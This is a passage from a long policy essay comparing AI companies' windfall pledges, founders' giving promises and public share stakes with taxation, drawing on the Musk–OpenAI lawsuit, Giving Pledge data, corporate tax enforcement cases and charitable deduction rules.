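Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, sued in 2024 to enforce the original promise. He accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of turning a charity into a money-making business. His claims included breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (profiting unfairly at the charity's expense).

In May 2026, a nine-person jury in Oakland decided unanimously that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The jury deliberated for about two hours, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk had three years to bring the trust claim and two to bring the unjust enrichment claim (The Free Press Journal's *The judge jury never actually ruled on the merits*). The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and said she had been ready to dismiss the claims "on the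 spot" (Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026).

Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal. The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing, so they didn't decide whether OpenAI had broken its promise (The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss*, 2026). In August he still hadn't filed the appeal, because other parts of the case were unfinished and the judge hadn't issued the separate judgment he needed. She had also sent the whole dispute to mediation (Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*).

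The case is a warning for anyone who relies on a promise that may take decades to pay out. OpenAI changed through a series of restructurings and deals, and a donor who waits to see how such changes turn out may lose the right to object. Musk also runs a competing AI company, which made it easy for OpenAI to question his motives. A distributor with no business of its own, and a duty to check the accounts every year, would be better placed to enforce such a promise.

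### The record of the Giving Pledge

The Giving Pledge has no legal force, so it shows how far rich people keep promises that nobody can enforce. In *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025), the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning think tank, compared estimates of the signers' wealth with public records of their gifts, focusing on the 57 American individuals and couples who joined in 2010.

Thirty-two of the original signers were still billionaires, and their combined wealth had grown by 283%, or 166% after inflation. Only one living couple, John and Laura Arnold, had given away enough to fulfil the pledge. Of the 22 signers who had died, eight had fulfilled it. The original signers had given an estimated $206 billion, but about 80% of that went to private foundations, which can take decades to spend it.

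The organisation behind the pledge called the report misleading and said it left out important kinds of giving. The signers promised to give away half their wealth during their lives or in their wills, so most still have time. The growth figure also covers only those who are still billionaires, so it leaves out anyone who gave away enough to drop below $1 billion.

Even so, the growth makes the promise harder to keep. An increase of 283% over 15 years is about 9% a year, after whatever these people gave away. Someone with a $10 billion fortune growing at that rate would have to give away about $900 million more in the first year to stop getting richer. Finding good uses for the money takes longer than earning it, so Anthropic's founders could have the same problem if their shares keep rising.

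### How governments collect from companies that resist

A tax authority can enforce a tax whether or not the company has promised to pay. It can demand documents, audit the accounts, charge interest on late payments and seize property if the company still refuses to pay. In the United States, the penalty for seriously understating a tax bill is usually 20% of the unpaid amount and can rise to 40% for the worst errors in valuing assets.

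Large companies often reduce the tax they owe by using transfer prices to book profits in low-tax countries, but they rarely refuse to pay what they owe. The EU Tax Observatory, a research centre in Paris, estimated that multinationals shifted about $1 trillion of profit to tax havens in 2022, or 35% of the profit they booked outside their home countries. The lost tax equalled nearly 10% of corporate tax revenue. In 2024 the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, estimated that multinationals shifted $1.42 trillion of profit a year and avoided about $348 billion of tax.

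Some economists think estimates like these are too high. Jennifer Blouin and Leslie Robinson found that official US data can count the same profit twice when one foreign subsidiary owns another, which makes havens look more important than they are. Even if the higher estimates are right, governments still collect most of the tax.

Profit shifting wouldn't help a company escape a well-drafted windfall clause, because the clause counts the whole group's profits, whether a subsidiary in Ireland or one in California earns them. A distributor would only have to add up those profits, whereas a national tax authority has to prove that the profit belongs in its own country.

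The American claim against Microsoft shows how long that proof can take. In 2023, 19 years after the first tax year in dispute, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) told the company that it owed another $28.9 billion for 2004 to 2013, plus penalties and interest, because of how it had divided its profits between countries. Microsoft disagreed, said that taxes it had already paid could reduce the bill by up to $10 billion, and began an appeal within the IRS that it expected to last several years.

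The sum was large but not enough to threaten Microsoft, which had made a profit of about $72 billion in its latest financial year, so the company could afford to fight for as long as it liked. When the IRS hired a private law firm to help with the audit, Microsoft challenged the hiring in court. It lost, but ProPublica reported in 2020 that business groups had meanwhile persuaded Congress to restrict the IRS's use of outside lawyers in audits.

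Governments do sometimes succeed in taxing very rich companies. In 2016, the European Commission ordered Apple to pay Ireland €13 billion in back taxes, ruling that Ireland had given the company illegally favourable treatment. A lower court overturned the order in 2020, but the EU's highest court restored it in 2024. Ireland received the money, even though its government had fought the case on Apple's side for eight years because it was more interested in attracting companies than in collecting the tax.

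The IRS couldn't collect quickly from Microsoft, and Ireland didn't want the money it could have collected much sooner from Apple. Still, the IRS is better placed than a charity would be, because it can keep paying its lawyers for 20 years and claim interest for the delay. A distributor with no other income might have to settle for less.

### Which is easier to undo?

A company can legally get out of a contract if the other side agrees, as OpenAI's cap shows. The nonprofit's board approved the exchange unanimously, with advice from independent financial advisers, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. But the board also oversaw the business, and its members included Altman, the business's chief executive. The attorneys general were the only participants whose sole job was to represent the public.

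A windfall clause would have the same weakness if the company could influence its distributor. Giving companies some say over the spending, as O'Keefe and colleagues suggested, would make the distributor more willing to agree when a company asked for better terms. Even a completely independent distributor could be tempted to settle, because $10 billion now may look better than a lawsuit that might bring in $100 billion in ten years.

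To undo or reduce a tax, a company has to persuade a legislature, which has also happened. In 2017, Congress cut the federal tax rate on company profits from 35% to 21%, with 51 votes in the Senate. A company with $100 billion of annual taxable profit would owe $14 billion less each year under the new rate, with no need for an audit or a trial.

But a tax repeal happens in public, and voters can elect a legislature that reverses it. The public can't restore OpenAI's cap that way, because the nonprofit has signed away its rights and the investors now own ordinary shares. Taxes are probably easier to weaken than a contract with a determined, independent distributor, but they are much easier to restore.

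A government can also leave a tax in place and stop collecting it properly. Congress gave the IRS about $80 billion in 2022, partly to audit large companies and rich people, and has since taken back much of the money. The IRS lost about a quarter of its staff in the first months of 2025. A company that expects fewer audits has less reason to be careful about its taxes, whatever the official rate.

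### Could a company become too powerful for any court?

O'Keefe and colleagues took seriously the possibility that the law might stop working against a company with a windfall. The company could hire the best lawyers, find gaps in the contract, or bribe and threaten judges, witnesses and lawmakers. It might also have AI systems far better than those of anyone trying to hold it to account.

A company that earned 1% of world output in 2026 would make about $1.26 trillion, nearly a quarter of what the US federal government collects in a year. At 10%, it would make more than twice what the government collects. Smaller countries such as Kenya already have trouble collecting even modest sums from technology companies.

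As precautions, the researchers propose that the contract name courts in places with strong legal systems and make the company pay the distributor's legal fees. Both terms are ordinary in commercial contracts. The researchers also suggest that the distributor could own shares in the company and have access to any AI that would give the company an advantage in a lawsuit. The shares would probably carry no votes, for legal reasons, so they would give the distributor money and information but no control. The promise of AI access is the weakest precaution, because a company that ignored the rest of the contract would presumably ignore that promise too.

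These precautions still depend on a state that can enforce the contract. If a company refuses to obey a court order, the distributor needs officials who will freeze the company's bank accounts or seize its data centres, and a tax collector needs the same officials. A company powerful enough to defeat them would escape both the Windfall Clause and a tax.

A company could escape a promise or a tax without being powerful enough to defy the courts. It might have enough influence in Congress to get a tax repealed but not enough to make judges void a contract. Or it might be able to persuade a small charity's board to release it from a promise but not be able to win over a majority of legislators. Both are more likely than a company openly defying the courts, and both have already happened in a mild form, with the 2017 tax cut and the end of OpenAI's profit cap.

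The worry about power is therefore mainly a reason to collect early, before a company can resist. Shares make this easier, because a company can hand them over years before it makes large profits. If the company later became rich enough to ignore a court, an independent charity or public fund could already have sold some of the shares and spent the money.

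## Do promises to give reduce the taxes that are paid or passed?

Giving shares away early also avoids some taxes. American law lets people give away shares without paying tax on the gain, and often lowers their other taxes. A promise to give could also make voters and legislators less interested in passing a tax.

### What a gift of shares costs the government

Suppose a founder in California owns $1 billion of shares that cost her almost nothing. If she sells them, she owes the federal government 20% of the gain plus a 3.8% tax on investment income, or $238 million. California taxes gains like other income, at up to 13.3%, which adds about $133 million and leaves her with about $629 million. Selling $10 million of shares can bring a tax bill of more than $3.5 million, according to The Business Times' *US blockbuster IPOs are creating new millionaires*.

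If she gives the shares to a public charity instead, nobody pays tax on the gain. The charity can sell them and keep the full $1 billion, while the two governments lose the $371 million they would have collected from her sale. She can also deduct the value of the shares from her other income, which saves her 35 cents in federal tax per dollar deducted, or another $350 million if she deducts the whole $1 billion.

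She probably can't deduct the full $1 billion, though. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax Issues Relating to Charitable Contributions and Organizations* (2026), her deduction for a gift like this can't exceed 30% of her income in any year, and she can carry the unused part forward for only five years. To deduct it all over those six years, she would need an income of about $556 million a year. Many founders have incomes much smaller than their fortunes. If she earned $10 million a year, she could deduct about $18 million in total and save roughly $6 million.

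### Do taxpayers cover 74 cents of every dollar?

Taxpayers lose as much as 74 cents in revenue for every dollar a billionaire gives to charity, according to the Institute for Policy Studies' *The True Cost of Billionaire Philanthropy*. Truthout's *Our Taxes Subsidize as Much as 74 Cents of Every Dollar Donated* traces the figure to law professors Roger Colinvaux and Ray Madoff, who counted 37 cents of income tax, 20 cents of capital gains tax and 17 cents of estate tax. The estate tax is 40% of the remaining 43 cents, which the donor would otherwise have left to her heirs.

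Rates have changed a little since this 2019 calculation. The deduction is now worth 35 cents, and adding the 3.8% investment tax brings the capital gains part to 23.8 cents. The total is about 75 cents.

This is the most the government can lose in federal tax, not the usual amount. It assumes that the shares cost nothing, that the donor would otherwise have sold them, that she has enough income to use the whole deduction, and that her estate would have paid estate tax in full. Founders often don't sell. As the Tax Policy Center (2025) explains, gains on assets that people hold until death escape income tax completely. The loss is much smaller under other assumptions:

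| What the founder would have done without the gift | Federal tax lost per dollar given, if she can use the whole deduction | If she has almost no income to deduct it from |
|---|---|---|
| Sold the shares and left the money to her heirs | 75 cents | 54 cents |
| Kept the shares until death and owed estate tax | 61 cents | 40 cents |
| Kept the shares until death and avoided estate tax | 35 cents | Almost nothing |

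The last column probably fits Anthropic's founders better, since their pledges are likely to be far larger than their incomes. If they gave away the full $112 billion, the federal government could lose between almost nothing and about $61 billion, and much of that would be estate tax it wouldn't have collected for decades.

Even when the government loses 75 cents, the charity receives a whole dollar, so the total available for public purposes goes up by the 25 cents that the donor's family gives up. Jon Feldhammer, a tax lawyer with clients in the AI industry, told The Business Times that donors never really come out ahead financially unless they care about the charity. But the donor decides how to spend the whole dollar, including the 75 cents that Congress would have controlled.

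The government also loses income tax revenue as soon as the donor takes the deduction, even if the money takes years to reach a working charity. The Institute for Policy Studies identified $12 billion in large gifts by Giving Pledge signers in 2022 and found that 68% went to foundations or donor-advised funds. Money can grow there almost untaxed. At a return of 10% a year, a dollar in a donor-advised fund becomes $2.59 after ten years, compared with $1.84 for an investor who pays 37% tax on the return each year. This growth eventually leaves more for charity but gives donors a reason to delay passing the money on.

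### Current limits on deductions

The limit depends on who gives, what they give and who receives it:

| Gift | Most the giver can deduct in a year |
|---|---|
| Cash from a person to a public charity | 60% of income |
| Long-held shares from a person to a public charity | 30% of income |
| Cash from a person to most private foundations | 30% of income |
| Long-held shares from a person to most private foundations | 20% of income |
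| Gifts from a company | 10% of taxable income |

In 2025, Congress passed a law that makes these tax breaks slightly less generous from 2026. People who itemise their deductions can now deduct only giving above 0.5% of their income. The law also reduces top earners' itemised deductions by two thirty-sevenths, so that each dollar saves them 35 cents instead of 37. In an example from the Congressional Research Service's *The 2/37ths Limitation on Itemized Deductions* (2026), a couple with $1 million of taxable income and $100,000 of deductions pay $2,000 more. A founder who could deduct $1 billion would pay $20 million more, which is unlikely to change her mind about giving.

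Companies can no longer deduct the first 1% of taxable income that they give away, according to Greenberg Traurig's *New Limitations on Charitable Deductions Take Effect in 2026* (2025). A company with $100 billion of taxable income that gives away $1 billion can't deduct any of it. If it gives $5 billion, it can deduct $4 billion and save $840 million in tax. If it gives $20 billion, it can deduct $9 billion that year and carry the rest forward.

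Under these rules, a company would often pay tax on money it gave away under a Windfall Clause. Until its profits reached 1% of world output, it would owe less than 1% of them under the clause, which would be too little to deduct unless it also gave to other charities. At 10% of world output, it would owe 18.1% of its profits but could deduct only about half of that. It could carry the rest forward, but if its profits stayed that high, new payments would use up the deduction limit every year.

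Shares that a founder puts in an LLC bring no deduction until they reach a charity, and the founder still owes tax if the LLC sells them first. So although an LLC is more flexible than a foundation, it costs the government less revenue, at least until the money goes to a charity. Payments to individuals never qualify as charitable contributions, so Anthropic couldn't claim a charitable deduction if its Public Benefit Fund sent money directly to workers who had lost their jobs.

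### Could a pledge stop a tax from passing?

Tax relief reduces what the government collects under existing law, but a pledge could cost it much more by preventing a new tax. O'Keefe and colleagues suggested that governments might be less inclined to tax a signatory heavily, and *The Windfall Clause* adds that people who expect a share of the windfall might press their governments to leave the company alone. It also notes that if the clause merely replaced a tax, the company would get a better reputation at no extra cost.

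Signing the clause could save the company much more than it costs. With profits of $253 billion, the company would owe $1.3 billion under the clause. If signing helped persuade Congress to drop a surtax of ten percentage points, it would save $25 billion.

O'Keefe and colleagues considered the objection that the clause might give companies political cover or make them feel entitled to behave worse elsewhere. They replied that many good policies carry this risk and that the clause would still be worth having. They added that its success would depend partly on governments and the public keeping pressure on signatories, but they didn't address the objection's point that the clause itself could weaken that pressure.

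There is good evidence that companies use charity to gain political influence. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020), by Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and colleagues, found that when a member of Congress joined a committee that mattered to a large American company, the company's charitable foundation gave more to charities in that member's district. The company's political donations followed the same pattern. The paper estimated that 6.3% of corporate charitable giving was politically motivated, 2.5 times as much as companies gave through their political action committees.

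In *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), Bertrand and colleagues found that soon after a company donated to a nonprofit, the nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same proposed federal rules as the company. Its comments were also more similar to the company's than other nonprofits' comments were. Companies may choose charities that already agree with them, so this can happen without any dishonesty by the charity. But if thousands of nonprofits hope for money from AI donors, some may hesitate to campaign for a tax on those donors.

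Neither study tested whether giving makes the public less willing to tax. The closest evidence comes from experiments on environmental policy. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz told voters, activists and government officials about companies' voluntary efforts to pollute less. Even fairly modest efforts made all three groups less likely to seek strict regulation. The effect was largest when every company in the industry took part.

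David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein found something similar in *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (2019). People were less supportive of a carbon tax when they could also choose the cheap alternative of signing households up for green energy unless they opted out. The effect disappeared when the researchers explained how little the alternative would achieve and made the tax seem less costly.

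These experiments make the worry about AI pledges more plausible, but the effect may be smaller because AI companies have not made a joint commitment and their promises differ enormously in size. Voters also hear from critics as well as companies, whereas people in an experiment respond to a short description. If the carbon tax result carries over, a pledge should weaken support for a tax less when voters know how much the pledge will pay and when.

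A pledge might even make a tax more likely. O'Keefe and colleagues worried that signing a Windfall Clause could suggest that a company expected to become enormous, which might make it a target for politicians who wanted to nationalise AI firms. They also thought that organisations funded by the clause could counter a monopolist's lobbying.

### When AI leaders ask for higher taxes

AI leaders who made pledges simply to avoid taxes would have little reason to ask for higher ones, but Amodei has asked for them. His January 2026 essay described the founders' 80% pledge, argued that private action wouldn't be enough, and called for progressive taxation, either general or aimed at AI companies in particular. He also told other billionaires that they would get "a bad version designed by a mob" if they didn't support a good version of such a tax.

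In June, Amodei wrote in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* that if AI permanently reduced the demand for workers, governments could pay for a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax.

OpenAI made a similar request in April. Besides taxes on automated labour and returns from AI, its policy paper suggested higher taxes on corporate income and on top earners' capital gains (Fortune, 2026). Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, also expects AI to shift income from workers to owners of capital, and told Fortune (2026) that it could automate 80% of current jobs by 2030.

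Advocates of higher taxes have already used these statements. Axios reported in May that Senator Elizabeth Warren had cited Silicon Valley's own warnings about a "permanent underclass" when she called for new taxes on wealth and data centres.

Supporting taxes in general is much easier than supporting a particular one. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the company's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and presents them as a starting point for discussion. By June, OpenAI had received more than 400 responses and was choosing recipients for research grants. Fortune (2026) reported that many readers wondered how far to trust the company's motives, and that critics called the proposals a cover for "regulatory nihilism".

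Amodei has been clearer about a kind of tax he dislikes. His January essay lists "poorly designed wealth taxes", along with bans on data centres, among proposals that wouldn't address the public's real concerns. He may be right about the design, since wealth taxes are hard to administer, but a billionaire who supports a good tax in principle and opposes every actual proposal will never have to pay one.

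A higher capital gains tax would also cost Anthropic's founders relatively little if they kept their pledges. Their shares were worth about $140 billion at the listing price. If they sold all of them, a ten-percentage-point increase in the tax would cost them about $14 billion. If they first gave away 80% of the shares and sold the rest, it would cost them $2.8 billion. Generous founders can therefore support this tax without expecting to pay much of it. This doesn't make Amodei insincere, because he would give up far more through the pledge than through the tax.

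### What have the companies and their funders lobbied for?

Anthropic has been far more specific about safety laws than about taxes. In his June essay, Amodei mentions two taxes but gives no rate for either. He calls for outside testing of powerful models in four areas of risk and for a government power to block dangerous ones, and says Anthropic helped pass AI transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. The company also published a legislative proposal on testing and a policy framework on job losses, and promised "substantial financial backing" for both. Its $40 million for Public First Action was for a campaign about AI safeguards.

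Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, are major funders of Leading the Future, a political group that opposes many state AI laws. Their spending is mainly about regulation, so it doesn't directly contradict OpenAI's ideas on tax. But it does show that the industry's leaders know how to campaign for policies they strongly want.

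Technology billionaires' clearest spending on tax policy has been to oppose taxes. Brin, whose company is one of Anthropic's largest investors, helped fund the campaign against California's billionaire tax. *Billionaire Bankrollers*, published by Inequality.org, counted 22 Californian billionaires who opposed the tax and found that their wealth had grown by more than 64% in 20 months. Many of them have no direct role in an AI company, and someone can oppose one state's wealth tax while supporting a federal tax on capital gains. Still, opponents put hundreds of millions of dollars into fighting the California tax, and there has not yet been a comparable campaign for the AI companies' own tax ideas.

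Other technology leaders talk about sharing AI's benefits without wealth taxes. Axios reported that Altman now favours giving everyone access to computing power, while Musk wants the federal government to send people large cheques. Musk argues that robots would create so much growth that the cheques wouldn't cause inflation. Even if he is right about inflation, the government would still have to fund the cheques through taxes, borrowing or income from assets it owns.

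### Is it easier to get a promise before the money arrives?

O'Keefe and colleagues wanted companies to sign while a windfall still looks unlikely and the promise costs little. If legislators wait to pass a tax until a company is rich, the company will have far more to lose from it and far more money to spend on stopping it.

California's vote supports part of this argument, since the people who would have owed the tax could easily afford to fight it. But O'Keefe and colleagues admit that a rich company could also spend its money on getting out of a contract. They add that public anger might push a tax through despite the lobbying, and that nobody can predict which side would win. They still prefer an early agreement because a long political fight would waste money on both sides.

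The argument also supports passing a tax early. Congress could pass a law now that taxed only profits above 1% of world output. Companies that thought they were unlikely to owe the tax would have little reason to spend much on opposing it, or to refuse a Windfall Clause. A later Congress could repeal the tax, but until then it would also cover companies that would never have signed a clause.

Promising early helps only if the promise binds the giver later. Anthropic's founders made their pledges when the company's shares were worth less than they are now, but they can still change their minds. This removes much of the advantage of promising early, because they have to decide again once giving has become expensive.

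### Do taxes and public spending reduce private giving?

Conversely, government funding could reduce private giving. Suppose a woman gives $1,000 a year to a food bank, and the government then taxes her $200 and gives it to the same food bank. If she cares only about how much the food bank receives, she will cut her gift to $800, and the food bank will be no better off. Economists call this crowding out. If she also enjoys giving for its own sake, she will cut her gift by less than $200.

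The size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers measure it. In *Government Support and Charitable Donations* (2017), Arjen de Wit and René Bekkers combined the results of many earlier studies. An extra dollar of government support reduced donations by an average of 64 cents in experiments, but was associated with an average increase of 6 cents in studies of real donations. People in a laboratory can see exactly what the government has contributed, while most real donors don't know how much public money a charity receives. Governments may also fund charities that are becoming more popular with donors anyway, which would hide some of the drop in donations that the funding causes.

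James Andreoni and Abigail Payne studied more than 8,000 American charities in *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?* (2011) and found that a government grant reduced a charity's private donations by about 75% of the grant's value, mainly because the charity did less fundraising. This matters less for AI founders who have already decided to give away most of their wealth, since they don't need to be asked.

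Even strong crowding out may not matter much when the public programme is very large. In *Faith-Based Charity and Crowd-Out during the Great Depression* (2007), Jonathan Gruber and Daniel Hungerman found that American churches cut their charitable spending by about 30% in response to the New Deal, which greatly expanded federal aid to the poor. The cut was only about 3 cents for each dollar the government spent, so poor people still received far more help in total.

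Crowding out should also be weaker when governments and donors pay for different things. A founder who funds malaria nets in Burkina Faso might stop if the United States started paying for the same nets, but she has little reason to stop because it has expanded unemployment insurance. When government spending fell instead, as American aid did in its 2025 collapse, private donors replaced only a small part of the lost money.

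Taxes can affect giving even if the government spends the money on something unrelated. A higher income tax makes a deductible gift cheaper. If top earners could deduct their gifts at 45% instead of 35%, giving away a dollar in cash would cost them 55 cents instead of 65, a fall of about 15%. The Congressional Research Service concludes from its review of the research that a 10% fall in the cost of giving increases donations by about 5%, so these donors would give roughly 8% more. The higher tax would also leave them with less money to give. Neither effect is obvious in the historical totals for giving. The 1981 tax cut raised the cost of giving by two-thirds for people in the top bracket, but American giving stayed fairly stable as a share of the economy.

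A wealth tax affects generous people differently because much of it comes out of what they would have given away. Suppose a founder has $1 billion, plans to keep a promise to give away 80% of her wealth, and pays a one-time wealth tax of $50 million. Her gifts fall from $800 million to $760 million and the amount she keeps falls from $200 million to $190 million, so charities bear $40 million of the tax. If she never intended to keep her promise, the tax doesn't reduce what charities receive.

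## How could commitments and taxes be combined?

A company that had signed a Windfall Clause could owe both a payment under the clause and a new tax on the same profits. O'Keefe and colleagues thought this might burden the company too heavily, so *The Windfall Clause* tentatively recommends letting an appropriate tax replace all or part of the clause payment.

### When should a tax replace the clause?

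In the examples O'Keefe and colleagues give, a well-designed global tax that most of the world accepts as legitimate should replace the clause, but a badly designed national tax should not replace a global clause that works well. They expected this distinction to be very difficult to write into a contract in advance, so they suggested that the company could petition once a tax had passed. An independent global body would then decide how much of the clause the tax should replace.

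Most real taxes would fall between those examples. Suppose Congress adds ten percentage points to the tax on very large profits and spends a fifth of the money on vaccines for poorer countries. The tax is national, but part of the revenue serves the clause's purpose. Or suppose many countries use the draft UN treaty to tax the same company's sales. That is closer to a global tax, but most of the money would go to countries with many customers, while the clause might have favoured the poorest. The independent body couldn't settle either case unless the contract said whom the clause was meant to help.

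The company would also choose when to petition, and it has no reason to do so unless it expects to save money, so the distributor would need the right to oppose the petition. A legislature could also repeal the tax after the clause has been lifted. A company released from the clause in 2035 could lobby for repeal in 2037 and, if it succeeded, owe nothing under either. The contract could prevent this by suspending the clause instead of ending it, so that payments restart if the tax ends.

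### One company under six arrangements

Suppose world output is $120 trillion and one American company earns 2% of that, or $2.4 trillion, before tax. At a 21% tax rate, the company owes $504 billion in tax. Under the clause, it owes nothing on its first $120 billion of profit, 1% of the next $1.08 trillion ($10.8 billion) and 20% of the remaining $1.2 trillion ($240 billion), for a total of $250.8 billion.

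| Arrangement | US treasury | Distributor | Total | Left for shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax alone | $504 billion | Nothing | $504 billion | $1,896 billion |
| Clause alone | Nothing | $250.8 billion | $250.8 billion | $2,149.2 billion |
| Both, with no tax relief | $504 billion | $250.8 billion | $754.8 billion | $1,645.2 billion |
| Both, with the gift fully deductible | $451.3 billion | $250.8 billion | $702.1 billion | $1,697.9 billion |
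| Both, with the gift fully credited | $253.2 billion | $250.8 billion | $504 billion | $1,896 billion |
| A new 10-point surtax replaces most of the clause | $744 billion | $10.8 billion | $754.8 billion | $1,645.2 billion |

If the company pays only the tax, nearly all the benefit goes to Americans. At foreign aid's current share of federal spending, about $3.6 billion would reach poorer countries. If the company pays only under the clause and the distributor divides the money equally among everyone in the world, people outside the high-income countries get about $209 billion. Shareholders keep $253 billion more than they would under the tax.

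Requiring both without any tax relief raises the most money. A deduction returns some of it to shareholders. The company gives away $250.8 billion but saves $52.7 billion in tax, so the treasury in effect pays 21 cents of every dollar given. (Present limits would let the company deduct only about $216 billion that year, which would save it about $45 billion.)

With a full credit, by contrast, the gift costs shareholders nothing, because the company subtracts all of it from its tax bill. The company can gain goodwill by giving away money it would have owed anyway, while the treasury loses $250.8 billion, about half of the tax. That would have been enough to pay $25,000 each to 10 million Americans who had lost their jobs.

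Still, the distributor receives as much with a credit as without one, and companies would have a strong reason to sign, so a credit could benefit people in poorer countries. But Congress would be giving up revenue equal to about five times what the United States now spends on foreign aid, and letting a private body decide how to spend it. If Congress were willing to do that, it could simply raise the aid budget instead.

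In the last row, a surtax raises $240 billion and reduces what the company owes under the clause by the same amount. The company pays the same total as it would under the ordinary tax and the clause, so it has little reason to fight the surtax, which makes the surtax easier to pass. But the $240 billion goes to the US treasury instead of the distributor. If the distributor would have given everyone an equal share, people outside the high-income countries would lose about $200 billion and get less than $2 billion back as aid.

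A replacement rule that only compares dollars would therefore tempt the company's home government to take money that would otherwise go to the distributor. A safer rule would count a tax only to the extent that its revenue goes to the people the clause was meant to help. The surtax would then reduce the company's payment by less than $2 billion. The rule should also ignore taxes that existed when the company signed. If the ordinary 21% tax counted, the company would owe nothing under the clause until its profits passed about 11% of world output.

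### Giving shares to the public

A company could also give shares to a public wealth fund, which would hold them for the public and spend or pay out the returns. Such a transfer would resemble a gift if the company agreed to it, but a government would receive the money, as it does with a tax.

In April 2026, OpenAI described one version, a fund of donated shares that would pay returns "directly to citizens", according to Semafor. In July, the Financial Times reported that Sam Altman wanted every leading American AI developer to contribute 5% of its shares to a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. OpenAI's 5% would have been worth about $42.6 billion, according to *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* in Tom's Hardware.

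The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a U.S. Senate bill from Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, would require AI companies to issue new shares to the government until it owned half of each company. This would halve every other owner's stake. The bill covers companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI, including from data centres, chips and advanced robotics.

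| | Altman's reported idea | Sanders's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Leading American developers that agree | Every company above the threshold |
| Size of the stake | 5% | 50% |
| Estimated value | About $800 billion | About $7 trillion |
| Who votes the shares | Not settled | A seven-member public commission |
| Who benefits | American citizens | People in the United States |

Neither plan is close to happening. In July, TechSpot described OpenAI's talks with the government as early and largely conceptual. *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) cites a later Washington Sun report that Altman had privately rejected the plan. A source told Reuters in July that Anthropic had not discussed government ownership with the administration, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

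Altman told Sanders in June that he wanted the public to own part of AI companies but couldn't support a 50% stake, Fortune (2026) reported. At the time, Sanders's bill had virtually no chance of passing, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*. Democrats have since won control of Congress, starting in January 2027, but President Trump could still veto the bill.

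When TIME asked Trump in October about the US taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). His officials have disagreed about what to do with any shares. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted them to fund Trump Accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund, a public wealth fund run by a national government.

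The administration already holds stakes in 41 companies, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. By 1 December, Trump was reportedly considering a stake in Nvidia too. These deals differ from Altman's idea because the government has usually offered something in return, such as the $8.9 billion it promised Intel for about 10% of the company.

### How large a tax is a 5% stake?

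A company that earns $100 billion and pays 21% in tax has $79 billion left. The owner of 5% of its shares has a claim on about $4 billion of that, so a 5% stake is worth roughly as much to the government as raising the tax rate from 21% to 25%. The 5% plan would therefore recover less than a third of what the 14-point tax cut of 2017 saves these companies. The 50% stake Sanders proposes would be like a tax rate of about 60%.

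Shares have some advantages over a higher tax rate. The government gets them right away, even from a company with no profits, and they rise in value along with the founders' untaxed shares. A later Congress could undo the arrangement only by selling the shares or handing them back, which is harder to justify to voters than a tax cut.

Sanders's levy would apply again whenever a company issued more shares, though he calls it a one-time tax. The company would have to give the government a new share for each one it sold to investors or gave to staff, which could discourage a lot of worthwhile investment.

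Suppose the government owns half of a company worth $100 billion, so the private owners have $50 billion. The company sells $10 billion of new shares and uses the money to build a data centre worth $15 billion. The company is now worth $115 billion, and the government still owns half. Private shareholders own the other $57.5 billion, but $10 billion of that belongs to the new investors. The original private owners are left with $47.5 billion, a loss of $2.5 billion, even though the data centre is worth 50% more than it cost. They would gain only if it were worth more than $20 billion.

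The company could avoid this by borrowing or by spending its own profits. Companies that run losses, including some of the most important AI developers, can't do much of either. Sanders could solve the problem by exempting shares that companies sell at a fair price. The government's percentage stake would then shrink as companies raised money, but its shares would gain value if the companies invested that money well.

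The bill also faces a legal risk. O'Keefe and colleagues warned that if the US government acquired shares in AI companies, a court might treat this as a taking of private property, which requires fair compensation under the Constitution. Sanders's bill calls the levy an excise tax, which may help it survive, but Reason (2026) describes it as seizing property. If the courts ruled that it was a taking, the government might have to pay for the shares, and the fund would no longer be a way of raising money. The government would avoid this risk if companies donated the shares.

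### Can a government regulate a company it owns?

Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that if the government owned part of OpenAI, it would have a financial interest in deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. This worry became more concrete because the Financial Times reported Altman's idea only days after Washington had delayed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Prospect suggests that a 5% stake might be a bargain for Altman if it protected the company from strict regulation or encouraged the government to ban Chinese competitors.

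Taxes create some of the same conflict. A government that takes 21% of a company's profits also gains when the company grows, and might hesitate to pass a safety law that would slow that growth. But a profits tax applies to all companies, so the government has little financial reason to favour one American developer over another. By contrast, if OpenAI gave the government 5% of its shares and a competitor gave nothing, the government would gain more when a customer chose OpenAI.

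Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told CBS News that the government would be like a referee with a personal stake in the teams. Financial disclosures show that President Trump also personally holds tens of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares, although the White House says outside institutions manage his investments independently.

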